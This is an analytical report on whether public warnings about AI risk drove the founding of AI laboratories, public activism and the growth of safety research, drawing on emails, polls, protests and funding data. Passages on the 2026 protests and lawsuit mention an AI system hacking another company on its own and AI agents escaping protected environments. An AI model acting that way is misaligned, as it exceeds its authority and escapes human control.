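On 25 May, Altman sent Musk an email that is reproduced in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. He had been wondering whether humanity could be stopped from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI", which would belong to the world through some sort of nonprofit, and said it would support all regulation.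 Musk answered that this was probably worth a conversation. They announced OpenAI in December.

This email is much better evidence than anything in DeepMind's history. Altman wrote it privately, before the company existed, and he reasoned directly from the danger of AI to a decision to build it. But he was pitching to a man he knew was afraid of AI, so he had reason to choose arguments that would appeal to that fear. The two sides of a bitter dispute also played a large role in choosing which emails became public.

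Musk's first response to the warnings was cautious. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) records that he gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, which raises awareness of the dangers of AI, to pass on to researchers working on the risks. MIRI and Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute each had an annual budget of about $1 million at the time, a tenth of his gift. Landau-Taylor adds that Musk and Ilya Sutskever, a leading AI researcher at Google, signed an open letter on AI safety at the institute's conference, months before they co-founded OpenAI. He treats the conference as the company's immediate inspiration.

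The sequence is suggestive, but Mallaby offers another explanation, that Musk had failed to buy DeepMind and needed a new plan. The emails support both accounts. In November 2015 Musk told his colleagues to announce $1 billion in funding, because $100 million would sound hopeless beside what Google and Facebook were spending, and he promised to cover whatever others did not. That commitment was a hundred times his gift to safety research, but it was only a promise, and he thought of OpenAI as a safety project too. The following February he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", and that it would be really bad news if DeepMind won.

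In a February 2023 tweet reproduced in the newsletter Smoking Robot (2023), Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He said that Yudkowsky had got many of them interested in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding when AGI was far outside the mainstream, and been "critical in the decision to start openai".

People who make the asymmetric-audience argument often quote this tweet, but it should be read with some caution. Yudkowsky, Altman's best-known critic, had been publicly blaming him and his peers for endangering humanity, so Altman was not a neutral witness when he said Yudkowsky was responsible. Torres, who agrees with the tweet's substance, thinks Altman was partly trolling. The 2015 posts name Bostrom as an influence and do not mention Yudkowsky.

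Dyos (2025), in *Sam Altman says he 'stalked' his OpenAI cofounder*, quotes Altman as saying that in 2014 people were afraid to talk to him because he was saying he wanted to start an AGI effort. If he has the year right, he wanted to build the technology before he published his warnings about it. *Superintelligence*, also published in 2014, could still have influenced him, but the posts and the email would then show how he justified the plan rather than how he came to it.

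### Anthropic

Amodei and six other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Mallaby describes them as a splinter group who thought OpenAI was not safe enough, and Landau-Taylor says they cited ideas about alignment as their justification. Fear of AI is therefore more clearly a motive here than at DeepMind. But the founders had already been building AI, so they had little need of public warnings to learn that it was powerful.

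Amodei had already done a good deal to speed up AI development. *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI* (2026) quotes an account by the journalist Karen Hao of a dispute inside OpenAI after GPT-2, an early language model. Microsoft was about to deliver a supercomputer with ten thousand Nvidia chips, and Amodei wanted to use all of them to train a new model. Many researchers doubted it would work, and some argued that a gradual approach would be more measured and scientific. Amodei saw larger language models as the fastest path to AGI and insisted on his plan, and other leaders backed him. If his concern about AI had brought him to OpenAI, this episode would belong on the harmful side of the comparison, and it happened before Anthropic existed.

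Anthropic's founding added another competitor. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, an extra team raises the risk of disaster if the teams are otherwise alike, but Anthropic's founders left because they meant to be different. The warnings probably made it easier for them to leave. Torres cites reporting that many early hires were effective altruists and much of the early funding came from wealthy technology executives with ties to that movement, including Jaan Tallinn.

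Dissatisfaction with the safety of existing AI laboratories has continued to lead people to found new ones. Musk signed an open letter in early 2023 calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, and four months later he announced a new AI company, xAI. Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024 to start Safe Superintelligence, which raised $1 billion within three months of its founding, according to Dyos. Mallaby says the rivalry between OpenAI and DeepMind was "like a competitive safety thing".

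### What would have happened otherwise

A list of founders who were worried about AI is weaker evidence that warnings led people to found AI companies than it seems, because people who expect AI to be powerful have more reason both to warn about it and to build it. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 technology entrepreneurs expect powerful AI within their lifetimes. Half of those 100 warn about it in public, and one in five starts an AI company, whether or not they warn. None of the other 900 warn, and 1% of them start AI companies. Then 10 of the 50 people who warn become founders (20%), compared with 19 of the 950 who do not (2%), even though no warning has changed anybody's behaviour.

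The order of events at least rules out the possibility that AI executives invented the danger to advertise their products. *AI risk was not invented by AI CEOs to hype their companies* recounts a 2009 stay with people worried about AI in the San Francisco Bay Area, the year before DeepMind began, and reports that there were about twenty of them locally. This tiny group had unusually rich friends, so it could well have affected who met whom, though it is much less likely to have affected the underlying science.

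Deep learning, the technique behind modern AI, advanced largely without help from the warnings. *Book Review* dates the current run of successes to 2012, when Geoffrey Hinton's laboratory at the University of Toronto trained AlexNet, a neural network that recognised images. Legg told TIME that Hinton had thought him pretty crazy for expecting human-level AI by 2028, and Hinton changed his mind only in 2023.

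The companies then competed for researchers for ordinary commercial reasons. In a February 2016 message in *OpenAI Email Archives*, OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman listed what rivals were paying. Google was giving one researcher $165,000 in cash and $600,000 in stock a year, and Facebook had verbally offered another about $1.25 million. Google had wanted to buy DeepMind partly because the father of Google co-founder Larry Page had worked on early AI as an academic. These firms would have kept developing AI even if nobody had warned about it.

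But they might not have aimed at AGI so directly. Altman describes a time when pursuing it openly could ruin a career. Google invented the transformer, the design today's language models depend on, but *Book Review* points out that language models were never as central to its strategy as they were to OpenAI's. *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI* argues that it isn't obvious anyone else would have spent millions on training them, but admits it might all have happened anyway. According to Mallaby, DeepMind was not too worried about OpenAI until ChatGPT came out in 2022. Hassabis told him "this is war" when Mallaby visited shortly afterwards.

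The most plausible source of acceleration was OpenAI's decisions to scale up language models and release one to the public. If warnings were critical to OpenAI's founding, they are partly to blame for that acceleration, which may have brought the race forward by some years. Torres's claim that there would be no race without the warnings goes well beyond the evidence.

OpenAI's founding emails support Landau-Taylor's concession that the race was between American companies and not against a foreign project, since the rival was Google. They give less support to his claim about the profit motive. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and a draft of its announcement described the pay as low compared with what others would offer. The founders' distrust of Google's intentions was enough to make them start OpenAI.

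### Were these founders better than the alternatives?

Defenders of the founders can accept that warnings brought them into the field and still deny that this did harm. If somebody was going to build advanced AI, it may be better that people who fear it did so than people who had never thought about the danger. An early start could even help. Chips would have kept improving while nobody scaled up language models, so a later start might have produced a sharper jump in capability and left less time to study each system. (The weakness of this last point is that the AI boom itself led companies to invest far more in chips.)

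Some of the founders' conduct supports the reply. Legg routinely told job applicants how soon AGI might arrive and what it might do, and he has led a team working on its safety. When Hassabis sold DeepMind, he bargained for autonomy and for a committee to oversee the technology. In a November 2015 email that OpenAI has since published, Altman planned to write into OpenAI's bylaws that the board must consent to the release of any technology that might endanger humanity. The leaders of almost every frontier laboratory have since called for a slowdown or pause that all the developers would observe, which executives who had never worried about AI probably would not have done.

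The safeguards have a poor record. *Book Review* calls Hassabis's oversight committee a complete failure because it no longer exists and Google has fully absorbed DeepMind. OpenAI's board fired Altman in November 2023 over his communication with it, but many employees threatened to leave and the company rehired him. In 2026 Hassabis stepped back from running DeepMind to work on medical applications. A founder's caution is less useful if investors, staff or a parent company can override it, or if the founder leaves.

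The reply also gets weaker with each new company. In 2010, the likely alternative to DeepMind was a laboratory whose leaders gave no thought to catastrophe. By 2015, the alternative to OpenAI was DeepMind, whose scientific founders had met at a safety lecture. Anyone who defends DeepMind because its founders understood the danger has to explain why a rival was then needed. Musk's answer was that Google should not control such a technology alone, and the fate of the oversight committee suggests he had a point. But founding OpenAI did not restore the committee's authority, and it gave DeepMind a competitor.

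Yudkowsky judges OpenAI especially harshly for this reason. He thinks people concerned with AI had begun to develop a spirit of cooperation, and OpenAI's launch wrecked it by turning the subject into a contest over who would control the technology. Some evidence supports this. According to the show notes of the podcast Unsupervised Learning, Hassabis once believed a single laboratory could handle safety all the way to AGI, and now thinks only governments can solve the problem. Musk had sat on DeepMind's oversight committee before he helped found its competitor. On launch day, Altman told Musk that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to OpenAI's entire staff.

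It is harder to know how much cooperation there was to wreck. A plan to leave the work to one company fails once someone else with money wants to take part, and Google and Facebook were already bidding against each other for researchers. In an October 2022 email that emerged from the lawsuit and is quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Altman told OpenAI's board that a step would discourage others from releasing similarly powerful models and make it "harder for new efforts to get funded". Fewer competitors might make the race safer, but any company with a lead would want fewer competitors regardless of safety.

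### Builders who were afraid

The founding histories pose a deeper problem for the asymmetric-audience argument because its two categories, ambitious actors and cautious readers, overlap whenever someone builds AI out of fear. In May 2015, Altman was an ambitious actor, since he had the means to start an AI laboratory and wanted to reach advanced AI before Google. He was also a cautious reader, since he had publicly argued that the danger called for protection.

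If the founders were cautious readers, then some of the most influential cautious readers acted on a huge scale, which contradicts premise 3. Warnings could still do net harm, but the harm would come from what the founders took them to recommend, and keeping warnings away from greedy people would not have stopped the founders.

OpenAI's founders also understood the danger, unlike the friend in Karnofsky's story. Within a week of OpenAI's launch, *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) attacked its plan to spread AI as widely as possible. In the essay's parable, leaders worry that one country might monopolise atomic weapons, so they send every household instructions for building one, and the world is soon destroyed. Somebody emailed the essay to Musk in January 2016, and he forwarded it to his colleagues. Sutskever replied with a competent summary of the problem, writing that if AI could improve very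 suddenly, and unsafe AI was easier to build than safe AI, openness would help someone unscrupulous build the unsafe kind. He proposed becoming less open as AI got closer, but continuing to share research for the time being because it helped with recruitment. Musk answered "Yup". They may have changed their view of secrecy, but they continued building AI.

For the danger of AI to be a reason to found a company, Altman had to believe that nobody could stop AI, that it mattered greatly who built it first, and that his group would do it better than Google. A warning that AI is dangerous implies none of these beliefs, but a warning about acceleration does encourage the second. If AI can rapidly improve itself, a lead of a few months might become permanent, so someone who expects an intelligence explosion has more reason to care who builds AI first than someone who expects gradual progress. The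 founders' pessimism about stopping AI and their confidence in themselves had to come from somewhere else.

A less charitable reading is that fear partly served to justify what the founders already wanted to do. Concern for humanity helped OpenAI recruit. Musk wrote that the whole point of its launch announcement was to attract top talent, and Altman reported that the staff felt confident against DeepMind's offers because DeepMind did not have "do the right thing" on its side. The danger may also have appealed to the founders. They brought up the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons themselves, though Mallaby had expected to need tact in raising it. Altman volunteered that he shares a birthday with Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. Hassabis was pleased that DeepMind's first office stood beside the crossing where the physicist Leo Szilard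 thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

One way to separate the two readings is to look at what the founders did when they could reduce the danger without building anything. Before OpenAI existed, Musk paid for safety research and Altman called for regulation, which suggests that the fear was real. But in June 2015 they were also preparing a letter on regulation. Altman advised releasing it only after the new laboratory got going, and Musk replied, "Agree on all".

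## Do cautious readers stay passive?

Most Americans think AI is developing too fast, most want the government to regulate it more, and very few have done anything about it. Premise 3 of the asymmetric-audience argument is that cautious readers seldom act on the danger. Because this premise concerns only what people do, polls about worry or support for a policy can't show whether it is true, though they give some idea of how many people might act.

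### Worry and support

In September 2026 the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, polled 2,140 American adults. 64% said AI was developing too fast, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, and only 8% said it was developing too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) had put the share who thought it too fast at 63% in February, with slightly different answer options. Opinion seems to have barely moved, even though an OpenAI system hacked into another AI company on its own in July (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*).

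Support for restraint is just as broad. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults in the September poll called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Navigator Research, 2026) found that 66% wanted more regulation, up six points since December 2025, and 12% wanted less. But people ranked AI behind inflation and the economy as a priority for politicians.

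How worried people seem depends heavily on the question. In a Fox News poll in late 2025, 63% of voters were extremely or very worried about AI, up 7 points in two years, which implies about 56% in 2023. Yet a 2023 survey by the research group Rethink Priorities, cited by Wilson in *Effective AI Outreach*, estimated that 72% of adults worried little or not at all about AI in everyday life. Both results can be right, because a person may be very worried when a pollster raises the subject and then not think about it for a month.

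Far fewer people expect AI to kill everyone. YouGov (2026) found that 22% of Americans agreed with Yudkowsky's claim that everyone on Earth will die if anybody builds artificial superintelligence. The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on such dangers, asks people to list three events that could cause human extinction within a century and counts how many mention AI unprompted. *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* gives the group's latest figure. The group reported 7% for early 2023 and 12% for mid-2023 in a comment on Johanna's *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk*. With a sample of 300, the margin of error is about five points, so the rise since early 2023 is probably real.

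People show less concern about extinction when they have to weigh it against other problems. Seismic Foundation's *On the Razor's Edge* (2025) surveyed more than 10,000 people in the United States and four European countries. Respondents ranked AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment. Their worries about AI included its effects on relationships (60%) and jobs (57%). Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports that extinction risk came last among the public's AI concerns in every demographic group in Seismic's polling.

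Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) found a slightly less bleak result in a later test of campaign messages, *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. Extinction came last of six themes overall but fourth among people aged 18 to 24. They also note that in various polls about 60% of people say they are concerned about losing control of AI. Most people may therefore share this worry, even though it ranks last when they have to choose.

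### What the message experiments measured

Trippenbach and colleagues, two of whom work at Seismic, argue that messages about extinction are a poor way to mobilise the public. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes, and showed them to 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly selected messages. Messages about jobs and children did best.

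This method forces people to choose, so they can't rate everything highly, as respondents often do. But it measures only relative preference. Suppose a message about jobs would lead 3 in 1,000 readers to write to a politician, and a message about extinction would lead 2 in 1,000. The extinction message would rank lower, yet it would still move people who would otherwise have done nothing. Nobody in the study had to write to a politician, so the study can't show whether even the winning messages would have worked. The focus groups give some reason to doubt that they would. People cared deeply about their jobs but rarely connected the threat to politics, because they often thought retraining was their own responsibility.

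The paper offers three psychological reasons why extinction messages might fail: people avoid reminders of death, they find it hard to engage with dangers outside their experience, and they underestimate exponential growth. The last is a particular problem for acceleration warnings, because a forecast in which AI takes over its own development within a few years will seem like fiction to readers who don't grasp how quickly repeated improvements compound. These explanations come from research on other subjects, and the message test was not designed to separate them.

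The paper's only direct evidence about behaviour is a record of internet searches. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low after the best-known warnings of 2023, and searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when the press covered suicides linked to chatbots. Searching takes little effort, so the low numbers count in favour of premise 3. Still, a worried reader might have searched for something else, or gone straight to a campaign's website.

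Other experiments tested whether arguments change people's minds at all. For *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, Nathan Young and a colleague asked Americans how likely advanced AI was to cause human extinction or disempowerment, showed them one argument, and asked again. They ran the study alongside their work for AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI. In the main round of 500 people, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% left it unchanged. The average estimate rose by about 1.3%.

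The survey included a dummy argument whose only claim was that AI might contribute substantially to music production. Respondents rated it the third most compelling of the eleven. As one commenter suggested, some may have meant that it was a good argument about music. Either way, the ratings are weak evidence of whether an argument for AI risk has persuaded anyone.

Wilson got a far more encouraging result. He gave each of 100 people one of four short texts about catastrophic risks from AI. Afterwards, 79% said they were more concerned and 81% said they were more supportive of federal regulation. They spent about three minutes on the whole survey on average.

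Much of the difference between 79% and 20% probably comes from the study design. Wilson asked people directly whether the text had changed their concern, rather than measuring it before and after, and offered three ways to answer "more" and only one to answer "less". He had no control group, and 20 of the participants were his friends and family. The texts may also have been better, but the study cannot show that.

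Johanna's experiment, for a master's dissertation at Oxford, is the most informative of these because it had a proper comparison. She randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to read an article about AI risk with a fearful, hopeful or mixed tone, or to a control group. The fearful article increased perceived risk the most: 9% of its readers gave existential risk from AI the highest rating, compared with 2% of the control group. All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI, and the fearful one increased support for a six-month pause in development the most.

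She also asked whether people intended to read more about the risks or start a conversation about them in the next six months. The fearful and hopeful articles both strengthened these intentions, but only slightly. She did not check whether anyone followed through, and she warns that she tested too many things without firm hypotheses. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, an experiment with 1,794 people in three countries, likewise found that every story tested increased concern, and that stories with an identifiable victim increased it most.

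Several experiments found that warnings can increase concern and support for regulation, at least for a few minutes. None of them observed anyone acting as a result, but if one reader in a thousand became a campaigner, an experiment with 1,200 people would probably be too small to detect it.

### What people have done

In March 2026 the campaign Stop the AI Race held a protest outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco. Transformer estimated the crowd at between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, mostly men. By July the numbers had grown, and Hunter (2026), in *Photos*, recorded hundreds of people marching from OpenAI's headquarters to the offices of Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

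But the growth was not steady. In September only about two dozen people came to a rally outside a technology conference in the same city, Torrez (2026) reports in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*. About two dozen also gathered outside OpenAI on 20 October. That gathering was part of a walkout across 50 American cities and college campuses, according to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026), so the movement may have been spreading even though the local crowd was small.

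The largest of these protests was in London. CiudadCCS's *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA* reports that nearly a thousand people marched towards Downing Street on 21 November to demand a pause in developing the most advanced AI. In *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*, Mills (2026) attributes that march to the campaign group PauseAI and reports that hundreds attended a second London march on 5 December.

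Membership might be a better measure of commitment than crowd size, but it is hard to interpret. The nonprofit Irreplaceable organised the October walkout, and its *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists eighteen partners, including National Nurses United, Women's March and the climate group Sunrise Movement. Together they must have many members, but most joined for other reasons, and a nurse whose union backs a walkout has not necessarily done anything about AI.

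On 12 November 2026, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, the consumer group Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued the AI developers Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco. Swenson reports that the plaintiffs want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models. The plaintiffs rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, and recursive self-improvement is one of five practices they call unlawful, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). As of 13 November, no court had ruled.

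The lawsuit also quotes executives who have said that their technology could cause catastrophic harm, so in this case cautious readers have used ambitious actors' warnings against them. It is less clear that the warnings prompted the case. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with the July hacking incident, in which it says hundreds of AI agents escaped from OpenAI's protected environments. The plaintiffs might have sued over that incident even if no executive had mentioned extinction.

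John Sherman's case is much easier to trace to a warning. He had worked in television and video production in Baltimore for decades and, by his own account, knew nothing about AI until he read Yudkowsky's 2023 article in *Time*, which predicted that everyone would die if somebody built a sufficiently powerful AI under present conditions. He now campaigns full time, as president of the AI Risk Network and head of a nonprofit that explains extinction risk to ordinary people. His case is a very clear counterexample to premise 3 because he had no previous interest in the subject and names the article himself. But it is one man's account of his own conversion, and nobody knows how many people read the same article and carried on as before.

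More action does not always mean less danger, as Sherman's career also illustrates. The Center for AI Safety hired him as director of public engagement but parted ways with him just over two weeks later, after clips emerged of him telling podcast listeners that the proper reaction to the AI race was to "burn them down", meaning the laboratories. He said he regretted the language. On 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house. Police arrested a 20-year-old who had written about extinction risk and had reportedly posted in PauseAI's online chat. PauseAI condemned the attack. A few acts like this could discredit many lawful campaigners.

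### Why most people do nothing

Most people who worry about AI do not protest about it, just as most people who worry about inflation do not. It is more useful to ask whether acceleration warnings produce less action than other messages would, or whether the people who hear them have nothing they can do.

Trippenbach and colleagues blame the message. If they are right, campaigns about jobs and children should attract larger crowds than campaigns about humanity losing control of AI. The protests of late 2026 don't clearly fit that prediction. In London, nearly a thousand people marched for a pause in advanced AI because of the risks to humanity, while a march two weeks later, whose causes included the environmental cost of data centres, drew hundreds. In San Francisco, a protest with signs reading "Water For People, Not Data Centers" drew about two dozen. These comparisons are weak evidence,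 since weather, publicity and the day of the week could easily explain the differences, but they don't suggest that the extinction message is uniquely bad at drawing protesters.

Sherman blames passivity on the lack of anything to do. He told Transformer that the task was to persuade people "that they can make a difference", not that superintelligence is bad. This agrees with Witte's theory that frightened people act only if they think action would work. It also fits Johanna's finding that people's support for regulation depended more on how effective they thought it would be than on how afraid they were.

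Irreplaceable's rapid growth is further evidence for Sherman's view. It launched in August 2026, and by mid-November it had organised a national walkout and its education fund had gone to court. Polls had shown majorities worried about AI well before the launch, so the organisation seems to have drawn on existing concern. However, the July hacking incident came just before the launch, and Irreplaceable campaigns on a broader set of grievances than most earlier groups did. Opportunity, message and events all changed within a few months, so it is impossible to say how much each contributed.

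Cautious people also had a part in the lack of opportunity. Transformer describes how researchers and donors concerned about AI long preferred to deal privately with executives and policymakers, partly because they feared that public attention would set off a race. In other words, they accepted something like the asymmetric-audience argument and acted on it. For years they gave the public little to join. Critics who now point to the public's passivity as a reason for keeping quiet are partly pointing to a result of having kept quiet. (This doesn't rescue the warnings that did reach the public. *Superintelligence* was a bestseller in 2014, and no mass movement followed.)

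### How many people does it take?

Premise 3 is true of the great majority of cautious readers but false of a minority. In the invented example with 999,900 cautious readers, the warning broke even when about 0.06% of them acted. The same share of the roughly 170 million American adults who think AI is developing too fast would be about 100,000 people, and reported protests have drawn far fewer. But the minority's size matters less than it may seem, because a full-time campaigner such as Sherman could contribute far more than the hundredth of a month of preparation assumed in the example.

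A small group can also act through institutions, such as courts, whose decisions don't depend on how many people support it. If the nonprofits won their lawsuit, the order would bind five of the world's leading AI developers. Trippenbach and colleagues cite research that credits nearly 300 American interest groups with a measurable policy outcome since 1945. They also cite a reason for pessimism: when the public ranks an issue low, elites and institutions determine what happens to it, and in AI policy those elites include a well-funded industry.

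Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, thinks a mass movement could even be harmful. In his view, the main assets of people who worry about extinction are the credibility of experts and the public's vague support for regulation, and a badly run popular campaign could ruin both. It might also replace the concern about extinction with more popular causes, such as local opposition to data centres. If Leicht is right, passive readers are still useful, because a legislator who proposes to restrain AI can cite their support in polls.

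Alex McCoy of Humans First, a political advocacy group, replies that Congress will deal with AI one way or another, and that the constituencies that organise will shape the law. His point seems stronger as long as AI ranks below inflation among voters' concerns, since a politician can safely ignore a majority that will not vote on the issue. But it also means that the people who do the most to restrain AI may be motivated mainly by worries about jobs, surveillance or their children. Ortutay and Sanders interviewed one voter, a truck driver in Minnesota, whose biggest worry about AI was the loss of jobs, including his own. If he campaigned for regulation, he might well make AI safer, but largely for reasons unrelated to acceleration warnings.

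## Have warnings brought in safety researchers and funders?

AI safety organisations had the equivalent of about 1,100 full-time staff in 2025, up from about 400 in 2022. Defenders of acceleration warnings can point to this field to answer premise 3, the claim that cautious readers seldom act on the danger. Few people would spend a career learning to control superhuman AI, or pay somebody else to, unless they first believed that it might exist. But this answers the premise only if warnings changed what these people did, and if their work made AI safer. The fiercest critics dispute that the work made AI safer.

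### A small field that is growing fast

About 600 of the 1,100 people did technical research, and the rest worked on policy, governance or advocacy. EA Crux Project's *Field Building Analysis* puts annual growth since 2020 at 21% for technical staff and 30% for the others. At 21% a year, the number of technical staff doubles in a little under four years.

The counts are rough, because they cover only organisations that do recognisable AI safety work. They miss many university researchers, and they include some people at broader institutes who mostly study other things. For example, they list 10 technical staff at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, but a researcher there estimates 18.

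Far more people have tried to join the field than have found jobs in it. AI safety research fellowships expect 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026, and many of these programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants. Nobody knows how many individuals applied, because some apply to several programmes. But anyone who counts only people with jobs in the field will mistake some rejected applicants for people who read the warnings and did nothing.

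The AI safety field is still tiny compared with the AI industry. Olson (2026) suggests in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that the people focused on AI safety might fit on a single transatlantic flight.

Technical staff numbers started to climb quickly around 2020, before ChatGPT drew public attention to AI in late 2022. AI products gave most people little reason for alarm in 2020, so warnings are a plausible explanation for the early growth. Policy and advocacy work sped up around 2023, when there were both more warnings and much better AI, so it is hard to separate their effects.

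### A book, a friend or a course

In 2023 Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the foundation that Karnofsky helped to lead, asked 329 people who worked on catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, to list the four most important influences on their careers. Asya, who works on the team that ran the survey, reports in *The case for AI safety capacity building work* that 25% named a university group, 20% named the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, and 12% named effective altruism conferences. In the same survey, 11% named Yudkowsky's writing and 4% named Bostrom's.

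These figures may understate how much written warnings matter compared with meeting people, because university groups often introduce their members to the warnings. Asya also collected individual stories, including Gabe's. He received a copy of *The Precipice*, Toby Ord's book about existential risk, when he arrived at Harvard. He joined a weekly dinner on the subject, went to a workshop, directed the university's AI safety team and eventually took a job at OpenAI. Marius received *Superintelligence* in his first week of university in 2015. He trained in machine learning to prepare for safety work and later founded Apollo, which tests AI systems for deception. In both cases the book came first, and people and programmes helped turn an interest into a career.

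Others were already worried. Max decided in high school that human-level AI would arrive in his lifetime and that it was important for it to go well, but he did not know that anyone was working on this. Adam had long thought that superintelligence would be frightening, but expected it to come after his death. He joined a reading group at Harvard and became more convinced that the problem was urgent as language models kept improving, so progress in AI partly served as a warning.

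These careers took years to develop. In an earlier survey by the same team, in 2020, the median respondent had first come across effective altruism or related ideas in 2015, at age 20. The experiments that measured readers' reactions within minutes would have missed nearly all such people.

However, the surveys can't show how often a warning leads to a career in AI safety, because they reached only people who had entered the field or come close to entering it. *Nobody understands what makes people snap into AI safety* describes rationalists who "believe in AI safety" but do nothing about it, and asks what makes other people drop everything for it. Premise 3 might be true even of most people who know the arguments well.

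Some people who say a warning influenced them might have entered the field without it. Three researchers interviewed for *How to become an AI safety researcher* named *Superintelligence* as particularly important to their decision. It was one of the main books about AI risk at the time, so people who were already curious would probably have read it. A conversation with a friend or a later book might have led some of them into the field instead.

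BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, has figures that come closer to measuring a counterfactual effect. According to EA Crux Project's second-hand summary, 123 of 342 people from BlueDot's 2022 course went on to work full time in AI safety, but only 20 of those 123 (16%) did so because of the course. If the same share applied to the 37 people in the 2023 survey who named Yudkowsky's writing, about six of them would owe their careers to it. The comparison is crude, since an essay that introduces someone to the subject may matter more than a course taken by people who are already interested.

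Asya's team also has a stake in the results. It ran the survey partly to evaluate its own grants, and 60% of respondents named at least one programme or organisation that it was funding. The question was open-ended, which makes it less likely that the team prompted these answers. But the high figure also shows how much the researchers' careers depended on a funder that somebody first had to persuade.

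### How the money arrived

In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) explains that he at first assumed AI specialists must have good grounds for their lack of concern and saw no point in arguing with the people who worried. He changed his mind after getting to know the researchers better, seeing how they received *Superintelligence*, and hearing reports from the Future of Life Institute's safety conference in Puerto Rico. Open Philanthropy, which grew out of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made AI risk a major priority in 2016.

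This is better evidence than most of the career stories, because Karnofsky was writing soon after the decision and named a book and a conference that were both warnings. The warnings seem to have persuaded him partly because the experts had no convincing answer to them. Progress in AI mattered too. In 2016, the foundation estimated at least a 10% chance that by 2036 AI would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Berger and Oehlsen say in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* that it based this forecast partly on the rate of progress at the time.

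Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the foundation committed $168 million to technical safety, security and building the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to exceed $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, more than in all of 2025. The *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026) reports smaller sums from other funders: Longview Philanthropy directed over $60 million in 2025, Macroscopic Ventures plans to give $100 million in 2026, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund plans to give $20 million to $40 million.

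These sums are large for the field's size but small compared with other spending. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) estimates that philanthropists gave about 20 times as much to climate work in 2023 as to AI safety in 2024. Companies spent more than $200 billion on AI data centres in 2024, over a thousand times what Coefficient Giving committed to safety that year.

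Some funders of AI safety work have also put money into AI companies. In 2017 Open Philanthropy granted $30 million to OpenAI, eight times the $3.75 million it gave MIRI, according to the *Timeline of AI safety*. In 2022 the team behind the cryptocurrency exchange FTX began funding safety work and led a large investment in Anthropic before the exchange collapsed that November.

Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers who created Skype, took up the cause of AI safety after reading Yudkowsky's essays in 2009. He became one of the field's most important early donors, and by 2021 his grants had reached $15 million to $20 million a year, helped by a rise in the price of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. He also invested in DeepMind, and in 2021 he led Anthropic's first major funding round, which raised $124 million from him and other investors, at least six times his grants for that year.

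Tallinn read a warning, took the danger seriously and acted on a large scale, but he funded both AI development and safety work, so his case does not fit a simple contrast between active builders and passive worriers. An investor who worries about AI may take the place of one who doesn't, and may give a company's leaders more freedom to be careful, but the company will still spend the investment on chips and researchers. Some of the money may also return to safety work. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, which could eventually pay for much more safety research than Tallinn has, if they choose to spend it on that.

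### Did safety researchers speed up AI?

Richard Ngo, himself one of the recruits, makes the most detailed case against them. He joined DeepMind in 2018 and OpenAI in 2021. In *What just happened?*, Ngo (2026) argues that people who worried about alignment did much of the work that made AI more capable, and that they justified it as safety research. He calls the process by which people tend to produce the opposite of their stated goals "pessimization".

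His main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Typically, people compare a model's answers, developers train a second model to predict which answers people prefer, and they then adjust the first model so that the second scores its answers highly. Paul Christiano, Geoffrey Irving, Jan Leike and Dario Amodei all worked on RLHF, and the first three saw it as a first step towards supervising AI systems whose work humans could not easily check. Ngo says the next step essentially never came. But RLHF made language models much better at following instructions, and he sees little difference between this research and what a far-sighted developer interested only in capability would have done.

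Several people also argued that safety research needed stronger models. Amodei told the journalist Karen Hao in 2019 that OpenAI wanted a language model that could hold a meaningful conversation with people about human values. He later led the large training run for GPT-3. As Ngo understands it, Christiano opposed the scaling strategy inside OpenAI, but Irving supported it.

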